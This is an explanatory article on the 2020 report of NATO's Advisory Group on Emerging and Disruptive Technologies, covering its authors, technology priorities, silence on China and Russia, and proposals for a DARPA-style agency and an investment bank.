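# The First Annual Report of NATO's Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (2020)

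## Who wrote the report, and why did NATO ask for it?

The *Annual Report 2020* of NATO's Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies is a short paper on how the alliance should find, pay for and adopt new technologies. In July 2020, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, appointed the twelve outside experts who wrote the report, which came out in early 2021. They named five technology domains, including artificial intelligence (AI). They also proposed a NATO research agency modelled on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and a NATO investment bank.

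NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of European and North American states founded in 1949. When the report appeared, it had 30 members, which it calls Allies. They take all decisions by consensus. NATO says that members do not vote but consult until they reach a result all of them can accept, both in the North Atlantic Council, the main political decision-making body, and in every committee below it. The alliance has little money of its own. *NATO’s direct funding arrangements*, a briefing from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts NATO's common budgets for 2024 at just under €3.8 billion, or about 0.3% of what the members had spent on their own militaries the year before. Most defence research and buying therefore happens in national ministries, though NATO can coordinate that work and set common standards for it.

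### How new technologies reached NATO's agenda

"Emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) is NATO's term for new technologies that it expects to change defence and security substantially. The two adjectives refer to different stages. In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, a study for NATO's Science and Technology Organization, Reding and Eaton (2020) classed data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound) as mainly disruptive. These fields have long histories, and Reding and Eaton expected them to affect military capabilities significantly within five to ten years, if they were not already doing so. They classed quantum technologies and biotechnology as emergent, with the full effect ten to twenty years away.

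Those seven fields were NATO's official list, which came from a roadmap. Soare (2021) recounts in *Innovation as Adaptation*, a brief for the German Marshall Fund, that NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which plans how the alliance's forces should change, first developed the roadmap. Work started in 2018, defence ministers approved the roadmap in October 2019, and the heads of state and government endorsed it at their London meeting that December. It was meant to give NATO's technology work a common structure and to make Allies think through what each field meant for deterrence, military planning, legal and ethical norms, and arms control.

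According to the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, defence ministers added two areas to the list in February 2022: novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion. Reding and Eaton had already included materials as the eighth field on their own list two years earlier. In February 2023, ministers added next-generation communications networks and dropped data as a separate area because they considered it part of all the others, leaving nine areas.

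In his *Keynote speech* (2020) to an audience from private industry that November, Mircea Geoană, then Deputy Secretary General, said that NATO members had led in military technology for seventy years, but that Russia and China were now racing to develop hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and AI. The alliance, he said, could not risk a second "Sputnik Moment". Armed forces, governments and large defence companies had produced nuclear technology, GPS and the internet, but universities, start-ups and commercial firms now often led the way in developing new technology.

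NATO was poorly placed to deal with the second of these changes because for decades its contacts had been with national armaments directors. David van Weel, the assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, told C4ISRNET in *Artificial intelligence leads NATO’s new strategy for emerging and disruptive tech* (2021) that work on EDTs "is being played in a different ballpark", meaning universities and start-up accelerators. Rob Murray, NATO's head of innovation, listed more obstacles in an interview with Swinscow-Hall, a writer at Imperial College London, for *White City a blueprint for security innovation says NATO Head of Innovation*. Public officials find it hard to see the benefit of projects that may well fail. Many member states had not yet digitised their public sectors, though several of the seven fields depend on digital data. Investors cluster in places such as London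 and California and may overlook engineers in central and eastern Europe. If the richer Allies went ahead without the others, their forces might lose the ability to operate together, which Murray thought could weaken deterrence.

In 2020, by Soare's account, NATO established the Innovation Board, a committee of senior officials chaired by Geoană, and an Innovation Unit inside van Weel's division. Edward Hunter Christie, the unit's deputy head, was lead author of NATO's 2020 white papers on AI and on autonomous technologies, according to a biography from the Aspen Institute. The alliance therefore already had technical expertise on its staff when Stoltenberg announced the Advisory Group in July. It wanted people with experience outside defence ministries, and it asked them to challenge existing approaches as well as supply expertise.

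The group had less than three months before it first met the Innovation Board, on 28 September 2020. It recommended which technologies NATO should pursue first, with particular attention to quantum technologies and to data as a strategic resource. According to NATO (2020), the experts also said that the alliance should reconsider how it deals with companies outside the defence sector and that it needed strong ethical principles. NATO's International Staff was to take the recommendations forward in consultation with the group. All four themes appear again in the report five months later, so NATO's officials knew the main advice well before the public did.

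### The twelve members

Allied governments nominated the candidates and Stoltenberg chose among them, according to CYBERSEC's *The Secretary General of NATO has selected the members*. CYBERSEC is a Polish cyber security forum that one of the twelve members helped to run. Denmark, for instance, nominated Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, according to her employer, DIGITALEUROPE (2020). The members came from outside NATO. The posts listed below are taken from the biographies that NATO published.

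| Member | Main post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Deeph Chana (chair) | Co-director, Institute for Security Science and Technology, Imperial College London | Physics, security technology |
| Izabela Albrycht | Chair, Kosciuszko Institute, a Polish think tank | Cyber security and digital policy |
| Galia Angelova | Institute director, Bulgarian Academy of Sciences | Language processing, AI |
| Bruno Bellier | Head of strategy and defence technologies, French Defence Innovation Agency | Chemical and biological defence |
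| Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl | Director-General, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association | Digital industry |
| Deborah Frincke | Associate director for national security sciences, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | Cyber security |
| Héctor Guerrero | Senior researcher, Spanish Ministry of Defence | Optics, nanotechnology |
| Kash Khorasani | Professor, Concordia University, Montreal | Control of unmanned systems |
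| Mark Mattingley-Scott | Principal, IBM | Quantum computing |
| Mart Noorma | Science and development director, Milrem Robotics; professor, University of Tartu, Estonia | Military robotics, space |
| Silvija Seres | Technology investor and company director | Algorithms, search engines |
| Angelo Volpi | Researcher, National Research Council of Italy | Rocket propellants |

NATO described the group's members as experts from the private sector and academia. Most were, but Bellier and Guerrero worked for defence ministries, Frincke for a US Department of Energy laboratory and Volpi for a state research council. Frincke had spent the previous nine years at the US National Security Agency. Bellier managed defence research contracts for the French state.

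The government members knew how a ministry turns a budget into research and where the process stalls, which was useful for a report about institutions. Others knew the commercial side, which NATO's staff mostly did not. Seres had worked on the AltaVista search engine in Silicon Valley and in management at Microsoft, and Frincke had started a cyber security company. Noorma had experience on both sides, at a firm that makes unmanned ground vehicles and on several NATO study groups. The biographies show less experience in ethics. Noorma sat on an expert committee on autonomous weapons at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, but no member's main field was ethics, the law of war or arms control, even though the group had put ethical principles among its first recommendations.

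Several members also had a stake in what NATO decided. Mattingley-Scott's job at IBM included developing its quantum computing business across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and quantum technology was one of the two areas the group singled out in September. Milrem works with armed forces and makes vehicles for them. Seres managed an investment fund, and the group later recommended new ways of financing young technology companies. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents more than 36,000 companies, had a second connection to the group through Albrycht, who had served on its executive board and on the supervisory board of Poland's largest information technology company. When the report appeared, Bonefeld-Dahl argued in DIGITALEUROPE's statement, *The innovation race on disruptive technologies requires close collaboration* (2021), that working with industry and academia was "fundamental" for NATO.

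NATO was a partner in an "innovation ecosystem" run by the institute of the group's chair, Chana. The ecosystem was a network of companies, universities and government bodies, and Murray told Swinscow-Hall that it was a blueprint for NATO's own thinking. The Advisory Group then recommended that NATO build a network of innovation centres and cooperate more closely with industry and academia.

The twelve experts agreed that NATO should spend more time and money on technology companies, but their agreement is weaker evidence for doing so than it would be from a panel with nothing to gain. NATO did publish their affiliations, and it would be hard to find twelve people who understood these markets and had no involvement in them. The overlap between their interests and their advice also doesn't prove that one produced the other, and Geoană, speaking for NATO, made much the same case for working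 with private firms.

### The document and its date

The report is short, with two chapters and under 4,000 words before the members' biographies. The group presented the contents as "initial reflections", and the report does not include costings or a detailed legal design for the bodies it proposes.

NATO's own Innovation Unit served as the group's secretariat. This gave the twelve members, who had full-time jobs elsewhere, the support they needed, and it brought their advice directly to the officials who would have to act on it. It also makes the report less independent than the group's membership suggests. The unit had views on what NATO should do, some of them already in print, and a secretariat can influence a text through the papers it supplies and the drafts it prepares. Where the report agrees with NATO's staff, it is hard to tell whether the group influenced the staff or the other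 way around.

Sources give different publication dates. DIGITALEUROPE announced on 25 February 2021 that the report had come out that day, and linked it to a meeting of EU leaders whose agenda included cooperation with NATO. A C4ISRNET article gave 1 March. NATO's own file is dated 3 March, which Soare also gives as the date of the alliance's announcement. Most likely, the group's members released the text first and NATO posted its copy the following week, but the evidence only narrows the date to late February or early March 2021.

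On any of these dates, the report came shortly after a more authoritative document, *Foster and Protect: NATO's Coherent Implementation Strategy on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, which defence ministers had endorsed at their February 2021 meeting. The strategy turned the 2019 roadmap into policy. "Foster" meant developing and adopting dual-use (civilian and military) technologies coherently. "Protect" meant defending against an adversary's use of EDTs and shielding Allied research and companies from interference. Van Weel said in early March that NATO would write a separate strategy for each of the seven areas, starting with AI and data. *Foster and Protect* was still internal to NATO then, and Soare was still waiting for its publication in June, so the public could read the experts' advice before the policy it was meant to support.

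Ministers had settled the strategy before the report was public, though the group's September recommendations may have influenced it. NATO had not yet decided how to organise and pay for the work, so the group could still influence those decisions. Van Weel said that officials were using its recommendations to plan how NATO would deal with start-ups and universities, and that they were to present those plans to Allies by the summer. The Reflection Group, a separate panel that Stoltenberg had asked for advice on NATO's political future, had reported in late 2020 and, as Soare notes, made similar proposals for new technology bodies.

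The Advisory Group's report is easy to confuse with the Secretary General's *Annual Report 2020*, which Stoltenberg released about two weeks later, on 16 March 2021. Overt Defense's *NATO Secretary General Presents 2020 Annual Report* (2021) describes a document of more than 140 pages on the alliance's work during the year, with figures such as a 3.9% real rise in defence spending outside the United States. That document is an official account of NATO's activities, whereas the Advisory Group's report gives the opinions of its twelve members.

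*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, the study by Reding and Eaton, had come out a year earlier, in March 2020. It is a forecast of about 150 pages from the office of NATO's chief scientist, and NATO said at the launch that it drew on a network of some 6,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. It is the better source on what NATO's researchers expected of quantum sensors or hypersonic weapons. The Advisory Group covered technology far more briefly and gave much of its space to how NATO should organise itself.

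NATO also used the name "annual report" for a policy document, the first *Annual Report on Innovation and EDTs*, which defence ministers endorsed in February 2022. It set out new activities and added the two areas mentioned above. The Advisory Group delivered its own second report that April. The group's term ended that year, and NATO's *Collaboration drives Innovation* (2022) introduced a new group of twelve in October.

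## Which technologies did the report stress, and what did it say about China and Russia?

In the first of the report's two chapters, the Advisory Group named five domains of science and technology of direct interest to NATO. Swinscow-Hall's *NATO should be a global driver of a values-based innovation agenda* lists them as machine learning and AI, the quantum scale, data security, computing-enabled hardware, and biological and synthetic materials. The group did not rank the five or present them as a complete list. Its September 2020 advice had singled out quantum technologies and data.

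### The five domains

Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program works out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It accounts for most of the recent progress in AI.

Quantum technologies exploit the behaviour of matter at the scale of atoms, where a particle can be in a combination of states at once and two particles can remain linked over a distance. Reding and Eaton wrote that militaries were interested in sensors that could find submarines, clocks that allow navigation without GPS, and computers that could break today's encryption. They expected precise navigation to mature around 2025, quantum computing around 2035 and the sensors around 2040. They warned that quantum computers might remain impractical throughout that period because their errors are hard to correct.

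Data security means protecting information while someone stores, sends or uses it. It includes encryption that a quantum computer could not break, and distributed ledgers such as blockchain, in which many computers hold copies of the same record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

Computing-enabled hardware is equipment with built-in processors and sensors, from robots to internet-connected household appliances. Reding and Eaton cited an estimate of 500 billion connected items by 2030. For armed forces, each device is a possible source of information and a possible way in for an attacker.

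The fifth domain, biological and synthetic materials, covers substances and organisms that scientists design at the level of molecules or genes. Examples include graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and living cells engineered to detect chemical weapons. The cost of this work has fallen quickly. Reding and Eaton put the cost of reading the first human genome at about $3 billion and the 2020 price at about $1,000. They thought that criminals and other hostile groups would also benefit from cheaper biotechnology.

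The group's list overlaps with NATO's seven official areas but does not match them.

| NATO's area | Treatment in the group's first chapter |
|---|---|
| AI | A domain, together with machine learning |
| Data | A domain (data security), and a separate argument about data as a resource |
| Quantum technologies | A domain |
| Biotechnology | Part of biological and synthetic materials |
| Autonomy | Context for the other technologies |
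| Space | A "theatre" in which states use technology |
| Hypersonics | Absent |

Computing-enabled hardware has no counterpart among the seven. Synthetic materials had none either until ministers extended the list in 2022.

Much of the mismatch comes from the level at which the group described technology. Its five domains are close to basic science and engineering, whereas NATO's list also includes a place (space) and a class of weapon (hypersonics). The domains cover some of what a hypersonic missile needs, such as heat-resistant materials and fast onboard computing, but ministers have to plan against the finished weapon. Reding and Eaton expected hypersonic weapons to mature around 2025 and defences against them around 2030. The group's list does not show this five-year gap, which was a serious problem for NATO.

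### AI: two examples and several gaps

The AI entry gives two examples of new approaches, neuromorphic computing and generative adversarial networks (GANs).

Neuromorphic computing imitates the structure of the brain in hardware. An ordinary computer keeps memory and processor apart and uses much of its energy moving data between them. A neuromorphic chip combines the two in networks of artificial neurons, many of which stay idle until a signal reaches them, so it can run on very little power. Reding and Eaton thought such chips might let a drone or a sensor identify what it detects without relying on a distant computer.

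A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into imitations, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real pictures and imitations and estimates the probability that each one is real. After each round, the discriminator adjusts to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more. In the ideal case, training ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish imitations from real pictures and gives every picture a probability of one half. Reding and Eaton discussed GANs as a threat, because an adversary could use them to make fake recordings of real people, then spread the recordings on social media.

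The entry does not mention large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and which now power chatbots and AI agents. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, an early and influential one, in May 2020, two months before Stoltenberg appointed the group. The omission is understandable, since Reding and Eaton saw early signs at the time that AI research was reaching a plateau. The most important military uses of AI in 2026 also differ from the group's two examples. According to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the US armed forces mostly use narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, while AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East.

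The report's list of promising research was bound to become dated. Its failure to discuss autonomous weapons or the reliability of AI systems is harder to excuse, because neither subject was new. Noorma, one of the twelve authors, sat on an expert committee on autonomous weapons. A year earlier, NATO researchers Reding and Eaton had explained that AI systems depend on large, carefully prepared training datasets and can fail in conditions those data do not cover. An attacker can also make small, deliberate changes to the input that lead a system to a wrong recommendation. Reding and Eaton added that opponents with fewer legal and ethical limits might let AI run the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

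These problems directly affect adoption, the group's main interest. Commanders need a way to test a system before they rely on it, and Reding and Eaton expected Allies to have difficulty agreeing on common tests. The report has no technical discussion of these problems because it is short and mostly about organisation. But since it urges NATO to adopt AI faster, it should have included at least a paragraph on when an AI system is ready for use.

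### Machines, data and the risk of conflict

The chapter discusses autonomy in terms of what the group called cyber-physical systems, in which a computer controls something physical, such as a self-driving vehicle, and adapts as sensors send it new data. The group expected these systems to keep spreading, people and machines to work together more closely, and disputes over privacy and personal data to grow as a result. An intruder who corrupts such a system's data can cause physical damage, which is a good reason to treat data security as a military matter.

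The group also compared data to water and energy, because unequal access to any of them could cause friction or conflict. In an argument that Swinscow-Hall quotes at length, it said that data collect in some parts of the world and leave others in "data poverty", and that organisations that gather data without consent can exploit the people the data describe. It added that those who can analyse data gain an advantage in obtaining ordinary resources, which widens existing inequalities. The group concluded that these conditions were "likely to precipitate digital and physical conflicts", which it called cyber-physical conflict.

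It offered no evidence or examples for this last step. The comparison with water is also weak, because a country that diverts a river leaves less for its neighbour, while a copied database is still there for its owner. Data are scarce only when someone restricts access to them. Restricted access can be valuable, though. Reding and Eaton noted that a government with unlimited access to its whole population's data has a clear advantage in training AI. That gives other states a reason to envy or copy it, but falls well short of a cause of war.

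The known cases of states stealing data or attacking the systems that hold it mostly involve powerful states spying on each other or disrupting an enemy's communications in a conflict that began for other reasons. They don't show that people or countries short of data start fights to get it. The argument is most plausible for ordinary resources such as fish or minerals. If one country's satellites and software let it find these before its neighbours do, the neighbours may well object, and data would have made an old kind of dispute worse. The group's reasoning supports the claim that unequal access to data could contribute to conflict, but not that it is "likely" to.

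### Talent, space and values

The chapter's other strategic resource was people. The group used the abbreviation STEM-B, which adds business to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, because an invention reaches the armed forces only if somebody can turn it into a product and a company. It wanted Allies to train more people with these skills and attract others from abroad. NATO researchers Reding and Eaton similarly warned that ageing populations and a growing mismatch of skills could limit how much new technology the alliance could absorb. An engineer who moves from Bulgaria to California doesn't add to NATO's total, so recruiting from abroad helps the alliance as a whole only when the recruits come from outside it.

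The Advisory Group viewed space differently from the rest of NATO. Allied leaders had declared space an operational domain in December 2019, alongside land, sea, air and cyberspace. Reding and Eaton described it as increasingly contested and quoted Stoltenberg's warning that an adversary could jam, hack or destroy satellites, about half of which belonged to NATO countries. The group saw space as an opportunity to use technology for global good and did not want NATO to go on "perpetuating archaic conflict narratives". The two views can be reconciled. Civilians everywhere depend on satellites for weather forecasts, navigation and communications, and debris from a single destroyed satellite can endanger many others. Deterring attacks in orbit is therefore itself a global good, though it requires a frank account of who might attack.

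The chapter's broadest recommendation was a "values-based" approach to innovation, which space was meant to showcase. The group wanted NATO to ensure that new technologies sustain peace and prosperity, in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 that range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. Chana told Swinscow-Hall that a society's values determine which technologies emerge and what people do with them. EDTs should therefore reduce the effects of conflict in the short term and remove the motives for it in the longer term, and neither is possible without "geopolitical consensus and action".

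Chana is right that technology does not develop by itself and that governments choose what to fund. But human rights and development goals are too general to settle the choices a defence alliance faces, such as how much autonomy to allow a drone. Soare's brief for the German Marshall Fund found Allies still divided in June 2021 on the ethical and legal details of using EDTs in war. The division has since widened. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief on AI by Eglit, Jermalavičius and Põder for the Estonian think tank ICDS, says that the United States now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while European governments concentrate on safe and accountable use.

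NATO officials also talked about values for a more competitive purpose. On 18 March 2021, Geoană told a CYBERSEC conference that the alliance should lead a values-based approach to defence innovation so that global rules would be shaped by its own values "and not by those who seek to undermine them" (NATO, 2021). He spoke about China and Russia in the same speech, whereas the Advisory Group had used almost the same words about values without mentioning either country.

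### Where NATO discussed China and Russia

The report contains no analysis of a technology race with China or Russia. It never mentions Russia, and it mentions China only in one member's biography. Readers will need other documents for NATO's thinking on the two countries in this period.

The fullest account is *NATO 2030* (2020), the report of the ten-member Reflection Group chaired by Thomas de Maizière, a former German defence minister, and Wess Mitchell, a former US diplomat. The group wrote that the West had led in militarily important research since NATO's founding, and that China, "and to a lesser extent Russia", was now spending heavily to overtake it. They said this effort included illicit technology transfer and intellectual property theft.

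The Reflection Group called China a "full-spectrum systemic rival", though not yet a direct military threat to Europe or North America. It said China aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030 and the leading technological power by 2049. China was also building long-range missiles, aircraft carriers and space systems, and using civilian research for military ends under its policy of military-civil fusion. The group considered Russia a declining power by economic and social measures, but thought it would probably remain the main military threat until 2030 because of its conventional forces, nuclear arsenal and readiness to use force. On technology, the group paid most attention to Russia's cyber attacks and its growing capabilities in space.

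The report called for competition with "large authoritarian states" over emerging and disruptive technologies to be a strategic priority. It recommended an alliance-wide threat assessment, a long-term plan to counter military-civil fusion in Europe, and a special intelligence unit to monitor military and technological cooperation between Russia and China.

Reding and Eaton reported that the US share of the world's research and development had fallen from 69% in the 1960s to 28% in 2016, while China's spending had risen substantially. They cited a survey in which 85% of Chinese companies were testing or using AI, compared with 51% of American ones. They also reported that Chinese academic papers on hypersonics rose from 139 in 2007 to 716 in 2017, while American papers fell from 233 to 207. Russia announced in late 2019 that its Avangard glide vehicle had entered service, and China deployed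 the DF-17 hypersonic missile the same year.

Some of the report's evidence did not point to a West in decline. The United States still paid for 81% of government defence research among the mostly rich countries of the OECD in 2017, and the readiness of Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons was open to debate. Publication counts are a poor guide to what an army can use. The figures show that China was catching up quickly in research, but they are much weaker evidence of which side would put new technology into service first.

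Commentators have attached a phrase to the Advisory Group's report that came from van Weel rather than the group. In NATO's news item on the report's publication, he said that the alliance "needs to win the technological adoption race", but he named no opponent. The word "adoption" matters because a country can invent a technology and still be slow to give it to its soldiers. Soare's brief for the German Marshall Fund cited the news item and described the race as one "against China and Russia". That is a fair reading of NATO's wider position, given Geoană's speech to CYBERSEC in March 2021, but Soare added the two names. Geoană was as vague as van Weel in an undated profile, *Mircea Geoană*, where he spoke of an adoption race with unnamed "competitors".

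The Advisory Group had good reasons to leave rivals out. NATO decides by consensus, and the Reflection Group reported that Allies gave different weight to different threats and that China was an important trading partner for most of them. Advice that named China might have stalled over wording unrelated to start-ups or research funding. The group's twelve scientists, officials and business people also had no special knowledge of Chinese or Russian forces, and two other NATO documents had covered the subject within the past year. Much of their advice would be sensible whoever the opponent was. Reding and Eaton cautioned against assuming that a rival's technology programme mirrors one's own, a mistake that talk of a race encourages.

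Still, the omission weakens the report. How fast NATO needs to move depends on how fast others are moving. Protecting research requires some idea of who is trying to obtain it and how, and Chana's hope for geopolitical consensus depends on governments that the report never mentions. The omission matters little for the organisational advice in the second chapter, but more for the choice of technologies. A minister with money for one programme cannot tell from an unranked list whether quantum sensors or new encryption should come first, because that depends partly on what Russian submarines and Chinese codebreakers can do.

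## What did the report tell NATO to change?

The report's second chapter is about NATO's own organisation. The Advisory Group thought NATO was badly prepared for the shift that Geoană had described, from military research to research by companies and universities. Contracts took too long for small companies, and too few of NATO's staff knew enough about technology to judge what those companies were offering.

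Delay hurts a young company more than a large one. A start-up may have enough money for a year or two, and it closes if it finds neither a customer nor a new investor in that time. Defence ministries are used to much longer periods. In Defence Procurement International's *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?*, van Weel said that fighter jets, frigates and tanks take around 10 years to decide on and another 10 to 15 to roll out, and then have to last for 25 to 40 years. The Reflection Group noted that NATO's joint defence planning allows four years for incorporating EDTs, and suggested that NATO consider a shorter period.

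The diagnosis is sound, but NATO could speed up only its own contracts. National ministries do most of the buying, and each has its own rules.

### Education, networks, financing and an ecosystem

The group divided its advice into four strands: education, innovation networks, financing and an innovation ecosystem.

On education, the report recommended training, hackathons, and scholarships for master's and doctoral students. A hackathon is a short event where teams build a rough working version of an idea. Officials who attend can meet engineers they otherwise wouldn't, and the engineers learn what problems armed forces have. Chana told Swinscow-Hall that organisations such as NATO should also bring together the experts they already have and take an active part in research, so that talented people would want to work there. NATO could hold a hackathon within months, but a doctoral student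 needs three years or more to finish and may then take a job elsewhere.

The Reflection Group had already proposed its own scholarship scheme. Each Ally would fund at least one student a year from another Ally to do postgraduate work at one of the funding country's leading universities. The proposal specifies who pays and sets a minimum of 30 students a year, details a ministry needs before it can agree.

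The Advisory Group also wanted a network of innovation centres with links to those that Allies already ran. It asked for a high-level working group, and for mission statements with performance indicators so that others could check whether the network was achieving anything. In its second report, NATO's *Annual Report 2021*, the group suggested indicators for DIANA, the start-up accelerator that NATO had by then agreed to create, such as the number of innovators who had used a test centre, found further investment or won a contract with a defence agency. Contracts are stronger evidence than test-centre visits because they show that armed forces want what the network produces, not only that it is busy.

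On financing, the group asked for faster contracts and clear market signals about what armed forces expect to buy, so that companies and their investors can judge whether a product will have customers. The group also wanted long-term investment in basic science, which companies tend to neglect because the results may take decades to become profitable and competitors can use them too. Murray told Swinscow-Hall that some national security start-ups had accepted money that turned out to come from a hostile state, which can put them out of business. His team was developing a standard for trusted investors that Allies could choose to adopt.

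Some scientists and investors avoid defence money altogether because it might damage their reputation. The group wanted NATO to address this "reputational risk" by publishing principles for the responsible use of new technology. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, reported that some banks were also avoiding defence companies by cancelling their accounts or declining to cover their export risks.

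DARPA had already seen public distrust hurt one of its programmes. In 2003, its Total Information Awareness programme was designed to find terrorists by searching a huge database. Civil liberties groups and members of Congress objected that it invaded Americans' privacy, and Congress limited the programme's funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

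NATO said that "robust principles of responsible use" underpinned *Foster and Protect*, but an internal strategy could not reassure anyone outside the alliance. The group was right to ask for public principles, though they would have to be more specific than the human rights and development goals in the report's first chapter. NATO would still depend on its members to follow them, because national forces own most of the equipment.

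The group misjudged how investors' attitudes would develop. In its second report, it still expected defence investment in its existing form to become "increasingly unattractive". But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made venture investors more comfortable with the industry, according to *A Joint Expeditionary Force Fund*, a 2023 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Its example is Anduril, an American defence company that raised $1.48 billion in late 2022.

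The innovation ecosystem is the broadest strand and overlaps with the other three. It is based on the triple helix, which means organised cooperation between government, industry and universities. Murray thought this suited an alliance built on cooperation between many parties. The group's two largest proposals, a research agency and a bank, would have given the ecosystem money and a way to choose projects.

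### How the agency and the bank would work

The proposed agency was called the NATO Advanced Technology Project Agency (NATPA). The Military Committee, in which senior officers represent every Ally, would first write problem statements describing what armed forces needed to be able to do. NATPA would then issue calls for proposals and fund consortia of companies, universities and research institutes that applied together. It would also plan how armed forces would adopt the results.

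The model was DARPA, which the United States founded in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The Congressional Research Service credits DARPA-funded research with contributing to stealth technology, the internet and GPS. The agency pays companies, universities and outside laboratories to do the research and runs no laboratories itself. It has a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers, and its budget for 2021 was $3.5 billion.

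Like DARPA, NATPA would have relied on outside researchers, but a committee would have supplied its problems, whereas DARPA's managers create their own programmes. Research that starts from officers' requests is more likely to be used, but less likely to produce something no officer had thought to ask for. Producing such things is one of the main reasons to have a DARPA.

The Investment Bank would support companies at several stages. It would offer grants, which pay for research and do not have to be repaid, and seed capital, a small early investment usually made in return for shares. It would also provide venture funding, which buys larger stakes in young companies in the hope that a few big successes will outweigh many failures. Allies would provide the starting money, and the bank would aim to fund itself from its returns later. The North Atlantic Council would oversee it.

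The bank would have found it difficult to live on its returns. Grants earn nothing, so its investments would have to cover them as well as staff and failed companies. For example, with invented figures, if Allies put in €500 million and the bank gave away €25 million a year, the investments would have to gain 5% a year after losses and costs just to keep the capital intact. Venture funds often wait years before they can sell their best companies, and until then the bank would be spending its capital. In its second report, the group still thought a fund could support itself with "diligent management", but by then the plan was for DIANA to make the grants and a separate NATO Innovation Fund to make the investments.

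### An invented company

In a hypothetical example, three graduates in Riga have built an underwater microphone with software that can distinguish a trawler's engine from a submarine's. They have enough money to last eleven months and know nobody in a defence ministry.

At a NATO hackathon, one of them meets a naval officer who suggests the nearest innovation centre. The centre tells the company about a new NATPA call. The Military Committee has asked for cheap ways to watch the seabed around cables and pipelines. The company applies together with a Norwegian university that has thousands of hours of recordings and an Italian manufacturer that can make the casing. The university hesitates to take military money but agrees after reading NATO's principles of responsible use.

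NATPA signs a contract within weeks and pays for the joint research, while a grant from the Investment Bank covers the company's first prototype. Trials in the Baltic go well. The bank buys some shares with seed capital, and NATPA works out with three navies how they would connect the microphones to their ships and train crews to use them. The venture fund then helps pay for a factory. Some years later, a larger firm buys the company, and the bank invests its profit in other start-ups.

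All this depends on at least one of the three navies ordering the microphone. NATPA could plan for an order, but it could not spend a national ministry's money. If none of the navies bought the microphone, the venture fund would own part of a factory with no customers.

### Where the two proposals came from

The Reflection Group recommended in November 2020 that NATO consider a North Atlantic version of DARPA or of the European Defence Fund, with research on AI as a key aim. The European fund gives grants to joint projects from at least three EU countries, while DARPA lets individual managers choose what to support. The Advisory Group took DARPA as its model, but NATPA's calls for consortia look more like the European fund.

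Soare overstated the agreement between the two groups by crediting both with the idea of a bank. The Reflection Group's recommendations on technology do not include one.

The idea of a bank came from a small team at NATO headquarters, which worked on it in 2018 and 2019 with experts in multilateral lending, or lending by institutions that many states own together, such as the World Bank. RUSI reports that the team modelled a balance sheet of about $300 billion, based on the military capabilities that Allies had agreed to provide and on how far their spending fell short of NATO's target of 2% of GDP. Interest earned on the bank's capital could have paid for other things, including a venture fund for new technology.

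The team briefed the Secretary General's office in 2019, according to the Atlantic Council's *How a new global defense bank*, but the plan stalled. Interest rates were low, so governments needed cheap loans less, and few people expected a war in Europe. Officials in defence and foreign ministries were often sceptical because they did not know how such banks worked, while finance ministries were more open.

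Bergmann and Cicarelli (2020), in *Open a Bank*, argued publicly for a bank in October 2020. The Center for American Progress, the Washington think tank where they worked, published their full proposal, *NATO's Financing Gap*, in January 2021. Their bank would lend mainly to governments, especially those of eastern Allies that still used Soviet-era equipment.

Investors would trust such a bank because of its richer members' good credit, so it could borrow cheaply and pass the low rate on to poorer members. Bergmann and Cicarelli pointed out that Germany then paid less than 0.5% on long-term debt and Romania more than 3%. If Romania borrowed $1 billion for fighter jets at 1% instead of 3%, it would save $20 million a year in interest. They estimated that the bank might need only $1.5 billion in reserve to lend $10 billion.

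That ratio is possible because governments usually repay their debts. Start-ups often fail, so a bank that mostly owned shares in them could not safely borrow several times its capital. The Advisory Group's bank would therefore have depended mainly on what Allies paid in.

| | Bergmann and Cicarelli's bank | The Advisory Group's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Military equipment and infrastructure | New technology |
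| Main recipients | Governments | Innovators and young companies |
| Form of support | Long-term, low-interest loans | Grants, seed capital and venture investment |
| Source of money | Allies' capital and borrowing | Allies' capital, later its own returns |
| Oversight | Finance ministers of participating states | North Atlantic Council |

The difference is one of emphasis. Bergmann and Cicarelli also suggested that their bank could invest in emerging technology, as DARPA does, and might add a venture capital arm and a start-up accelerator. The team at headquarters had also considered a venture fund. The Advisory Group's proposal resembles that fund without the large lending bank whose interest income would have helped pay for it.

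The similarity may not be a coincidence. Murray had been discussing a NATO bank with Allied officials since 2018, and he led the unit that served as the Advisory Group's secretariat. He later helped to write the RUSI commentary and proposed the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank, which grew out of the same plan. This suggests that some of the outside advice NATO received had started at its own headquarters, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the group included people who knew venture capital well enough to think of a fund themselves.

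### What the group left open

The group promised steps that NATO could take within months. NATO could have acted on a few of its proposals almost at once, such as setting up a working group or starting staff training, but opening a bank would have taken longer. The report has no costings, legal design or timetable, and it does not rank its recommendations. A minister who agreed with all of it would still not know whether NATPA needed €50 million a year or €2 billion. Without a ranking, Allies could carry out only the cheapest measures and say that they were following the group's advice.

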